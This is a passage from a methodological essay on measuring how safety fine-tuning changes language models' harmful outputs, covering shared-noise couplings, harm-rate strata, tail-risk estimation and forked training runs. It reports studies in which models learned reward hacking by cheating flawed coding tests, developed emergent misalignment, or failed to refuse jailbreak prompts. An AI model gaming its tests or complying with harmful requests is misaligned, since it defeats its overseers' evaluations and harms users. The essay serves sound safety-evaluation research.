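The coupling is monotone, meaning that no draw can produce an induced harm. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of p, it picks "Sure" when the random number for "Sure" exceeds the one for "Sorry" by more than log((1 − p)/p). This threshold is 0.41 for the untreated model and 0.85 for the safety-tuned one. Any difference above 0.85 is also above 0.41, so whenever the safety-tuned model picks "Sure", the untreated model does too. The corrected share is therefore 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the correction rate is 25%, which equals the lower bound, whereas independent draws would give 70%.

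This follows from a more general property, which Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler picks token A under one set of probabilities. With the same noise and new probabilities, it can switch to token B only if B's probability has risen relative to A's. Oberst and Sontag proved that Gumbel-max sampling has this property and that, with only two possible outcomes, the property implies monotonicity. Using simulated sepsis patients, they developed the method to find the patients whose results would have differed most under another treatment policy, so that doctors could review those cases.

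### Longer answers

With more than two possible tokens, counterfactual stability no longer guarantees that fine-tuning never turns a refusal into a harmful answer. It compares individual tokens, but many different tokens can begin a harmful answer. Fine-tuning might make refusals more likely overall and still increase the probability of one harmful opening by a larger factor. With the same noise, the model can then refuse before fine-tuning and give that harmful answer afterwards.

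Longer answers also diverge, because once two answers differ by one token, each model continues from a different text and its later probabilities change. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve and had the model continue with the same noise. The stories were the same at first, but Lyra lost the love of her crew and family, while Maeve was reunited with her lost love. Each random number is also tied to a position in the text, so if one answer contains an extra word, later random numbers no longer line up with the same content.

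Shared noise still has some effect on longer text. Chatzi and colleagues took answers to 2,000 questions from each of two models, replaced one token in each answer, and had the model rewrite the rest. The new text was closer to the original when the model reused the same noise than when it used fresh noise. This was also true with top-k and top-p sampling, common methods that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens but don't guarantee counterfactual stability.

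An evaluator who has stored harmful answers but not the noise used to generate them may still be able to use a coupling. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise consistent with an existing text and reuses it to generate a counterfactual version. Its method can also adjust how closely the new text resembles the original, which in a safety test could change which harmful answers count as corrected.

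### Fewer samples, but different pairs

The strongest practical argument for shared noise is that comparing models takes less computation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* compared three Llama models of different sizes and three compressed versions of the largest one on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. Each model answered every question ten times, with different noise each time, and the paper compared sharing the noise across models with drawing it independently for each model.

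Shared noise changes only which answers the evaluator pairs. Each model on its own still samples from its usual probabilities, so its expected score stays the same. If two models tend to be right or wrong on the same noise, some of the random variation cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. For the two smallest models on college computer science questions, shared noise let the evaluator estimate the difference equally accurately with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models. For very different models, the scores had almost no correlation, so shared noise helped little.

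The researchers expect the method to work well for fine-tuned versions of the same model, which would include many safety comparisons. If every prompt's harm rate fell from 20% to 5% and the coupling were monotone, an evaluator would need 39% fewer samples than with independent draws to estimate the 15-point fall with the same precision. This saving doesn't depend on any belief about which harmful answers fine-tuning corrected.

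But results that depend on the pairs can change. The researchers also had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers to 500 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. With independent draws, the largest Llama model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first. With shared noise, only the original came first. Ties between these two models' answers were 24% more common with shared noise, which may partly explain the change. The correction rate also depends on pairs, so the two methods will generally give different values for it.

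### One prompt with a harm rate of 50%

Suppose both models answer a prompt harmfully half the time. The average effect of fine-tuning on this prompt is zero, but the strata depend on how the evaluator pairs the two models' answers.

| Pairing | Corrected | Induced | Persistent | Never harmful | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Shared noise, identical models | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
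| Opposed draws | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

To produce opposed draws, the evaluator can pick one random number between 0 and 1 and use it for both models. The untreated model answers harmfully when the number is below 0.5, and the safety-tuned model does so when it is above 0.5. Each model on its own still gives a harmful answer half the time, so all three pairings fit the same harm rates.

The 0% result holds only if the two models are identical; being equally harmful is not enough. Suppose the untreated model begins with "Sure" or "Sorry", each half the time, and fine-tuning only replaces "Sure" with "Certainly". Each model picks whichever of its two tokens has the larger random number. An induced harm occurs when "Certainly" has the largest number, "Sorry" the second largest and "Sure" the smallest. This is one of six equally likely orders, so the induced share is about 17%, and so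 is the corrected share. Shared noise therefore gives a correction rate of 33% for a change of wording that made the model no safer.

### What a convention can establish

Defenders of shared noise can reply that evaluators need some rule for pairing answers, and that this one is sensible. If fine-tuning changes nothing, shared noise shows no corrected or induced harms, while independent draws can show many of both. The coupled-generation study describes the two runs as possible worlds that differ only in the model, with the aim that no model "will have better luck than others". The method requires no extra computation. It also matches ordinary practice, since the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a form of Gumbel-max sampling.

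These are good reasons to use shared noise in a test. An evaluator who runs both models this way can truthfully report how many harmful answers became harmless, and how many harmless ones became harmful, for that sampler and those random seeds. Others can reproduce the counts with the same setup, and the pairs can help a developer see how fine-tuning changed the answers.

However, the count depends on the sampler as well as the models. Oberst and Sontag show this with another common sampler, which divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome and picks the interval containing a random number. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, which an intervention changes to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A case that originally had the second outcome moves to the third if the intervals follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to the fourth if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3.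 The order has no effect on any probability, so no data on outcomes could show which order is right.

The first of these results is odd because the third outcome had become less likely, and Oberst and Sontag proposed counterfactual stability partly to rule it out. Their argument rests on intuition. Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, in work cited by Chatzi and colleagues, argue that stability needs a justification specific to each application and that it sometimes allows the very counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

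I don't think deployment provides such a justification for language models. When a developer replaces an old model, the new one answers users with new random draws, and nobody runs the old model on the same noise. Two couplings with the same harm rates therefore predict the same number of harmful answers for users.

The choice of coupling can still reverse a decision. Suppose the probability of a harmful response falls from 20% to 5% on every prompt, and the developer gives induced harms five times the weight of removed ones. The developer would reject the new model if the draws are independent, but release it under a monotone coupling. An evaluator should therefore choose the coupling before seeing the results, name it in the report, and give the full range next to the single number.

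## Does "would have been harmful" pick out a fixed set of prompts?

The choice of coupling matters because the unit so far has been a single answer. If the unit is instead the prompt, an evaluator can run both models on it as often as necessary and observe the same unit with and without safety fine-tuning. Whether this removes the need for bounds depends on what "would have been harmful" means for a prompt.

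To tell a patient's own response to a drug from chance variation, medical researchers need to give that patient both the drug and a placebo more than once. According to *Response heterogeneity*, an article on personalised medicine in psychiatry and chronic pain, such trials are rare because they tend to be too long, too expensive or unethical. They also depend on each treatment wearing off completely before the next one starts. N-of-1 trials, which are randomised crossover trials in a single patient, come closest to this design, but *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* notes that they mostly suit stable conditions and treatments with reversible effects. These restrictions don't apply to a language model with fixed weights, since each run can start from the same prompt with no trace of earlier runs.

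Repeated runs determine the harm rates p0(x) and p1(x), but not how individual answers before and after fine-tuning pair up. If the harm rate on one prompt falls from 50% to 25%, the correction rate on that prompt could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, however many answers the evaluator collects.

### Strata based on a harm rate

Suppose the evaluator instead defines the target stratum as all prompts with p0(x) above 10%. Membership depends only on the prompt and the untreated model, so fine-tuning can't change it. The stratum is like a group of patients whose average blood pressure was above some level before the trial. The effect of fine-tuning in this stratum is an ordinary subgroup effect, the average of p1(x) − p0(x) over its prompts. It needs no bounds because it doesn't involve pairs of answers.

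In the test set from the discussion of retesting, 100 prompts had a harm rate of 50% and 900 had a rate of 5%. Fine-tuning halved every rate. The stratum of prompts with a harm rate above 10% before fine-tuning consists of the 100 high-rate prompts, whose rate falls from 50% to 25%. These numbers don't depend on any assumption about coupling. The definition also avoids Dawid and Didelez's complaint about imaginary strata, because the evaluator can measure which prompts belong to the stratum.

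However, this stratum differs from the set of answers that would have been harmful. Half of the untreated model's answers to the stratum's prompts are harmless, and the stratum leaves out the 900 low-rate prompts, which account for 45 of the 95 harmful answers expected from one run of the test.

An evaluator could apply the threshold to both models, so that a prompt counts as harmful under a model if its harm rate is above the threshold. The evaluator can then observe both potential outcomes of every prompt and count the prompts in each of the four strata. But these counts depend heavily on the threshold, as the same test set shows.

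| Threshold | Prompts above it before fine-tuning | Prompts above it after | Correction rate for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 3% | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 30% | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Fine-tuning has the same effect in every row. The correction rate varies between rows because a prompt counts as corrected only if its harm rate crosses the threshold, no matter how far the rate falls. It is safer to use the threshold only to choose the prompts, and then report their average harm rate under each model.

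A threshold makes sense if the concern is prompts that reliably produce harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how many prompts routinely produce a behaviour by taking the share that produce it at a rate above a chosen threshold. They call this share the "behavior frequency" and tried thresholds from 10% to 90%.

The evaluator also has to estimate which prompts are above the threshold. Suppose they collect ten answers per prompt from the untreated model and keep the prompts with at least two harmful answers. About 99 of the 100 high-rate prompts would qualify, but so would about 78 of the 900 low-rate ones. The selected group's harm rate would be about 38% in the answers used for selection and 30% in new answers, compared with 50% in the true stratum.

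The gap between 38% and 30% is regression to the mean again. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) examines a similar problem in social experiments that group people by their predicted outcome without treatment. It shows that using the full control group both to make the predictions and to measure the effects can cause substantial bias. Leaving each person out of their own prediction, or repeatedly splitting the sample, corrected the bias well in realistic settings.

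For a language model, using one set of answers to select prompts and another for measurement removes this bias, but it doesn't keep low-rate prompts out of the group. Keeping them out requires more answers per prompt. With 100 answers per prompt and a rule of more than ten harmful ones, only about 10 low-rate prompts would enter the group. Prompts with a true rate very close to the threshold will remain hard to classify.

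### How much membership depends on the draws

If nearly all prompts had harm rates of 0 or 1 under the untreated model, it would hardly matter whether the evaluator defined the stratum by a rate or by a single draw. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how consistently four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters respond to 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the model is supposed to pick the most likely token every time. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

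Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. Some of these prompts were labelled only as refusals or partial answers. With yes-or-no grading, the average share of prompts with more than one label across the four models fell from 25% to 18% if partial answers counted as harmful, and to 11% if they counted as harmless.

These figures combine the effects of chance and temperature. A prompt can have a different harm rate at each temperature, so an evaluator who reports p0(x) also needs to state the temperature. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, 13% to 24% of prompts changed label across the five seeds.

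Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts got different labels on different seeds. Some of these changes came from the judge, which occasionally labelled identical answers differently, but the models' answers also varied. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five seeds for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Larsen suspects that small rounding differences in the graphics processors caused this variation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that turning off random sampling makes every prompt's harm rate 0 or 1.

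Most prompts were stable, but stability varied by topic. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this standard, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The definition of the stratum may therefore matter most for borderline requests, where it is also least clear what counts as harm. All the models were fairly small and the prompts contained no jailbreaks, so the proportions could be quite different for larger models or jailbreak prompts.

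Sampling more answers per prompt can greatly increase the number of prompts that have failed at least once, even if the average harm rate stays the same. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Keita and Akin Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts on two models, first with 5 answers per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 answers | Qwen 2.5 7B, 150 answers | Gemma 3n E4B, 5 answers | Gemma 3n E4B, 150 answers |
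|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

A prompt with harm rate p fails at least once in n independent answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harm rate of 1%, this is about 5% with 5 answers and 78% with 150. Such a prompt can also fail in the shorter run but not in the longer one, which happened with seven prompts for Qwen and eight for Gemma.

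The number of prompts that "would have been harmful" depends on how a model's answers are sampled and how many are drawn, so neither 771 nor 1,554 is the true number. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

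If a sampler gives every token some chance, any harmful text has a probability above zero, so with unlimited answers every prompt would eventually produce a harmful one and the target stratum would be the whole test set. Samplers that exclude unlikely tokens can prevent some of these failures, but the number of prompts that have ever failed still depends on how many answers the evaluator samples. If the evaluator instead classifies prompts by whether their harm rate exceeds a threshold, extra answers only make the classification more accurate.

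Even a harm rate can change greatly when the same request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the paraphrases. A 10% threshold would put that paraphrase in the stratum but not the original.

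That paraphrase had the highest estimate of the 25, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. But when the researchers directly sampled answers to the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner. An evaluator who cares about requests more than exact wordings could treat each request as the unit and average its harm rate over many paraphrases. Fine-tuning that fixes only the original wording would then lower that average only slightly.

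### Live conversations

In real use, each conversation usually gets a reply from only one model, and almost every conversation is unique, so the logs contain almost no repeated answers to the same prompt. An evaluator can therefore estimate harm rates only for groups of conversations that share measured features, such as topic or language, and has to apply the bounds to those groups to learn about the correction rate. In the earlier two-group example, the range narrows to 95%–100% only if the logged features separate the two groups.

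Replaying conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, makes repeated sampling possible again. A logged conversation cut off after one of the user's messages is a long prompt, so an evaluator could have both models write the next reply many times and estimate each model's harm rate.

This works for one reply, but what the user writes next depends on that reply. Suppose the untreated model answers a dangerous question and the user asks for more detail. The safety-tuned model might have refused, and the user might then have reworded the question or left. In that case the request for more detail would not exist, so it would have no natural outcome under the safety-tuned model, just as patients who die in Rubin's trial have no quality of life. An evaluator can still send the whole exchange to the safety-tuned model, but the exchange includes a harmful answer that this model might almost never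 give.

Williams and colleagues checked how much error comes from using conversations logged with an older model. After the release of GPT-5.4, they compared its replies in conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2 with its replies in conversations from its own deployment. If the test setup had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error for any type of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their predictions. These results concern successive releases of one product. The error could be larger when comparing a model with safety fine-tuning to one without it, because frequent refusals would change what users write.

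A developer can avoid relying on old conversations by choosing at random which model writes each reply. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. At each suitable step, a random draw decided whether to intervene, for example by reviewing an action before the agent carried it out. An intervention can change all the later steps and how many there are, so the researchers grouped steps only by what had happened before the draw. They could then estimate the average effect on the final outcome for each group without replaying any task.

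The same design could show how the choice of model for one reply changes the chance that the conversation later becomes harmful. This effect might be measured among all conversations in which the model has already refused twice. The developer has to specify which model writes the later replies, because that choice can change the effect. Sawarni and colleagues estimate one effect with later interventions still random and another with no later interventions, which requires extra modelling assumptions. Neither estimate shows what would have happened in a particular conversation.

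Some harm depends on what users do with an answer, which repeated sampling can't reveal. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes drawing a second reply for the same context and storing it with the one the user saw. The relative probabilities of the two replies then make it possible to estimate how a feature such as friendliness affects users on average. For safety fine-tuning, an evaluator could draw one reply from each model and grade both texts. But the user reacts to only one of them, so the evaluator can't observe what the user would have done after reading the other.

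### Rare failures at scale

A threshold of 10% can exclude the prompts that cause most of the harm, because low-rate prompts can be very numerous. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will produce one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

Suppose that 100 out of a million requests have a harm rate of 50% and all the others have a rate of 0.1%. The 100 high-rate requests produce about 50 harmful answers and the others about 1,000. If fine-tuning eliminates harm on the high-rate requests and changes nothing else, harm falls by 100% in the stratum of requests with rates above 10%, but the total number of harmful answers falls by less than 5%.

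If fine-tuning also halves the harm rate of the other requests, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the correction rate for all the answers that would have been harmful is between 52% and 100%. The width of this range comes entirely from the unknown pairing of answers to the low-rate requests. Each request adds very little, but there are nearly a million of them. If the answers were drawn independently, the correction rate would be almost 100%, mainly because a second answer to a low-rate request is almost always harmless, whichever model gives it.

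Measuring such low rates directly takes a lot of sampling. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they sample from a version of the model that they altered to produce harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, which makes the estimate correct on average. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

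An evaluator also has to allow for prompts too unusual to appear in a test set. Jones and colleagues forecast the harm rates of such prompts from the highest rates in a small test. They convert each prompt's harm rate p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten prompts and extend it to estimate, for example, the highest harm rate to expect among 90,000 prompts.

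They also calculate the probability of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ)).

This can be high even if every individual rate is low, as with the million requests a day.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest harm rate among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The method assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution, and the researchers checked its forecasts only for sets of prompts up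 to about a thousand times the size of the test set.

A developer could forecast the highest harm rate separately for the untreated and safety-tuned models. If each forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten, the developer could detect a thousandfold fall in that rate, but could not tell whether fine-tuning had halved it.

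## Training runs and checkpoints as the units

A developer may want to know whether a model as a whole, rather than its answers to particular prompts, would have shown the behaviour without safety training. The unit is then one training run. Y(0) records whether the run would produce a misbehaving model without the safety data, and Y(1) records whether it would do so with the data. A run is corrected if it would produce a misbehaving model only without the data.

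This works best for behaviour that a model either picks up during training or doesn't. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with flawed tests, so that it could earn rewards by cheating the tests (reward hacking). In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost 100% of the time by the end of training, so nearly any threshold would count those runs as harmful.

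### When a run counts as harmful

Harm rates often don't clearly separate harmful runs from harmless ones, so the evaluator needs a rule. For example, a run might count as harmful if the final model gives harmful answers to more than 5% of a fixed set of 1,000 prompts.

If a model's harm rate is close to the threshold, the random seed used in training can determine whether the run counts as harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data with the safety questions removed. They repeated each setup with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests on one seed and 82% on another, after four passes through the same data. Random sampling of the answers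 may account for some of the gap. With a threshold of 80%, only the second run would count as harmful. These runs weren't safety training, but the order of the training examples and other random choices affect safety training too.

The rule also has to specify when in training the test takes place. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and still showed no significant misalignment, but misalignment rose sharply after that. The run would therefore count as harmless if tested at step 8 and harmful if tested at step 40.

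### Forked and unforked runs

Zhang and colleagues index a run's two potential outcomes by a variable T, which is 1 if a training stage took place and 0 if it did not. The effect of the stage is the difference between the two final models' scores on some measure.

Their method estimates this effect without retraining. It calculates how a small change in the weights carries through the later steps, then adds up the effects of the stage's individual steps. It only works with a score that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Whether a run crosses a harm threshold doesn't change smoothly, so the method can estimate how far a score moved but can't directly classify a run as corrected or persistent.

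The evaluator can instead train both versions. In a forked design, the evaluator continues training two copies of a saved checkpoint, with the safety data in only one of them. Each checkpoint then gives a pair of outcomes. In an unforked design, the evaluator trains separate models with and without the safety data. This gives only p0 and p1, now the shares of untreated and treated runs that misbehave, so the correction rate has the same bounds as before.

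Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used a forked design to study text added near the end of pretraining. They copied a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model six times and trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got descriptions of harmful requests with critiques of unsafe draft answers. They then gave all six copies the same instruction tuning and the same preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models rate more highly. They repeated these later stages with three seeds.

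After instruction tuning, the web and safety copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. An evaluator who tested the models only after instruction tuning would have concluded that the safety text made no difference. These figures cover only refusals, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' output was.

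Forking late in training saves money because both branches share all the training up to the fork, but few studies have enough runs to reveal much about strata. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used one seed for most of its comparisons because more runs would have taken too much time and computing power. One run with the safety data and one without it can't give a useful estimate of either share.

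Jose and Stastny had four or five runs per condition. They gave some models documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to stop it from leading to wider misalignment. Among runs that learned to hack, the four with the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 and the five without them had scores of 0.25 to 0.36, so the documents seem to have made misalignment worse. They found a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008, which is the smallest an exact test can give here because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. Jose and Stastny also warn that error bars based on all the test samples pooled can understate the variation between runs, because many answers from one model still count as one run.

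This comparison raises the problem that principal stratification was designed for. The documents also made models learn to hack more reliably. If some runs hacked only because of the documents, the two groups of hacking runs contain different kinds of runs, like the two groups of survivors in Rubin's drug trial. A fair comparison would use only runs that would hack with or without the documents, but those can't be identified from unforked runs.

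### Ten forked pairs

Suppose an evaluator forks each of ten checkpoints into a treated and an untreated model, and six of the untreated models misbehave but only two of the treated ones. These shares alone put the correction rate between 67% and 100%. With ten pairs, only three tables are possible, because both models can misbehave in zero, one or two pairs.

| Corrected | Persistent | Induced | Never harmful | Correction rate |
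|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 83% |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

An evaluator with ten unforked runs of each kind couldn't tell which of these rows occurred. With forked runs, the evaluator can tell, because they know which two models came from the same checkpoint. If it was the middle row, the correction rate among these pairs is 5 out of 6, or 83%, and the safety data induced misbehaviour in one pair.

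The ten pairs are only a sample, though, and the correction rate depends on just six of them. An exact 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 6 runs from 36% to 99.6%. The induced share is estimated at 10%, with an interval from 0.3% to 45%. An exact McNemar test comparing the five corrected pairs with the one induced pair gives a p-value of 0.22, so these results can't even establish that the safety data made misbehaviour less common.

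The interval from 36% to 99.6% is wider than the range of 67% to 100% because it allows for sampling error, while the range treats the shares of 60% and 20% as exactly known. With only ten unforked runs of each kind, a 95% interval that allowed for sampling error would run from 0% to 100%, so the difference in width doesn't mean that forking made the evidence worse.

With 100 forked pairs in the same proportions, the interval for the correction rate would narrow to about 71% to 92%, whereas no number of unforked runs could narrow the range beyond 67% to 100%.

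### Whether a pair is one unit

The 83% describes ten pairs of runs. To treat it as a fact about the ten checkpoints, the evaluator has to assume that each branch would turn out the same way if retrained.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, describe a network's final weights as the result of its starting weights and a series of random influences during training, such as the order of the examples and small differences in hardware calculations. To see how much the starting weights matter, they copied each network partway through training, slightly changed one copy, and trained both with identical randomness. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to lead the copies to different solutions.

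Pretrained networks were far more stable, which suggests that a fork late in training is more likely to give repeatable results. But stability varied between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues measured differences in the networks' weights, internal activity and training loss, so their results don't show how often such differences change whether a model is harmful.

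Using the same seed for both branches doesn't solve the problem. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same seed, starting weights and data order, the weights differed after the first step because of tiny variations in GPU calculations. By the end, the distance between the two runs' weights was 94% of the usual distance between runs with different seeds. In short fine-tuning tests with the same base model and seed, the training losses matched for two steps and diverged at the third.

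With software that makes every calculation repeatable, an evaluator could treat a checkpoint together with a seed as the unit and observe both of its outcomes. But the safety data changes which examples the model sees at each step, so the evaluator needs a rule for what counts as the same randomness in the two branches. This rule is a convention, like shared noise for single answers, and another rule could give a different table.

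de Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, examine the same issue for people. A subsidy might raise one person's chance of joining a programme from 20% to 50% and another's from 70% to 75%. Neither person belongs to a fixed group that joins only because of the subsidy; the subsidy changes the probability by different amounts. Applied to training, this means that each checkpoint has one probability of leading to misbehaviour without the safety data and another with it.

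Suppose these probabilities are 60% and 20% for all ten checkpoints, and the randomness in the two branches is independent. The expected counts are then as follows.

| | Corrected | Persistent | Induced | Never harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in ten pairs | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Observed | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The observed table is as close to the expected counts as whole numbers can be, so it provides no evidence that the safety data reliably corrects some checkpoints and not others. All ten checkpoints could be identical, with the differences between pairs due entirely to chance in training.

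Settling this takes repeated runs, not just a single pair per checkpoint. Suppose the evaluator trains two untreated copies of each checkpoint with different seeds. If every checkpoint has a 60% chance of leading to misbehaviour, both copies will misbehave for 36% of checkpoints. If 60% of checkpoints always lead to misbehaviour and the rest never do, both copies will misbehave for 60% of them. de Paula and Tamer prove more generally that an evaluator can learn how much the probabilities vary from a few observations per unit, and how they relate to treatment effects from many.

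An evaluator with enough repeats of both branches could estimate the two probabilities for each checkpoint, apply the bounds to it and average the results, as with prompts. This takes far more compute than resampling answers, because each new observation requires another training run.

### Carrying a stratum from one checkpoint to another

A developer who has found the prompts on which one model fails may want to reuse that list for another version. Chang and colleagues tested how well this works with 150 models of one billion parameters each. They started with 25 data recipes, which differed in the pretraining text and how it was filtered and mixed. For each recipe, they pretrained three models with different seeds, then safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each jailbreak prompt and calculated how often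 the model failed to refuse.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their non-refusal rates on each prompt | Chance that a reliable failure carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The correlations are corrected for noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt. A "reliable failure" is a prompt that a model fails to refuse at least 90% of the time, and it carries over if the other model's failure rate on that prompt is also at least 90%.

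Most of the fall in the correlation comes with a new pretraining run, even on the same data. Changing the data as well makes little further difference. Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed gave a correlation of 0.844, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for models pretrained on the same data with different seeds. The list of prompts that break a model is therefore mostly specific to one pretraining run.

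Even when two models share a pretraining run, a quarter of the reliable failures don't carry over, probably in part because some prompts have rates close to the 90% threshold.

The ranking of attacks changes too. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates, standard texts that people wrap around a harmful request. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data recipe.

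The factors that affect how often a model fails differ from those that affect which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues divided the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates among three sources.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

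The intervals are wide, but the estimates suggest that about half of the variation remains among models with the same pretraining data and safety data. The average rate from one checkpoint is therefore a rough guide to the rate for another checkpoint made the same way. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time, taking the order of the six-model averages as correct.

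Forking one checkpoint ten times, with a new seed each time, shows how the safety data affects that checkpoint. To make a claim about all models trained on the same data, researchers need forks from several separate pretraining runs, because the pretraining run accounts for about a third of the variation in average failure rates.

All 150 models had received safety training, so these results describe how p1(x) varies between models. The target stratum depends on p0(x), which Chang and colleagues did not compare. p0(x) might vary less between models than p1(x) does if models without safety training comply with nearly every prompt, or more if their responses are more erratic. Chang and colleagues also measured failures to refuse, which include responses that do no harm. They found a similar pattern in smaller models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, but tested none larger than one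 billion.

The effect of the safety data may not carry over either. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points when they forked a checkpoint that had seen 49 billion tokens. They measured this before removing test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. The same amount of text reduced the loss of refusals by 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens and by about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. A correction rate from early forks could therefore be much too high for a model near the end of pretraining.

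Schreiber and Goldstein compared a wider range of models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each of two seeds, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code, which amounts to a small forked design. Emergent misalignment appeared on both seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. In 3 others, the difference between the copies was statistically significant on only one seed.

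If a run counts as misaligned when it shows a significant difference, those three models change strata when the seed changes. But a significant result on one seed and a non-significant result on another don't prove that the seed mattered. For Llama 3.1 70B, the copy trained on insecure code scored worse on both seeds, by 0.99 and 2.06 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Reporting the size of the difference for each seed, rather than only counting significant results, would show this agreement.

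## Does safety training cause harm or refusals where there was no harm before?

The word "only" in the developer's claim rules out induced harm, and so does monotonicity. A single prompt whose true harm rate rises after fine-tuning would refute both, but a rise in the observed rate may be due to chance.

### Prompts that seem to get worse by chance

Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, and both models have a harm rate of 20% on each of 1,000 prompts. The evaluator collects ten answers per prompt from each model. On about 388 prompts, the safety-tuned model will give a larger number of harmful answers than the untreated one. On about 24, its observed harm rate will be at least 40 percentage points higher.

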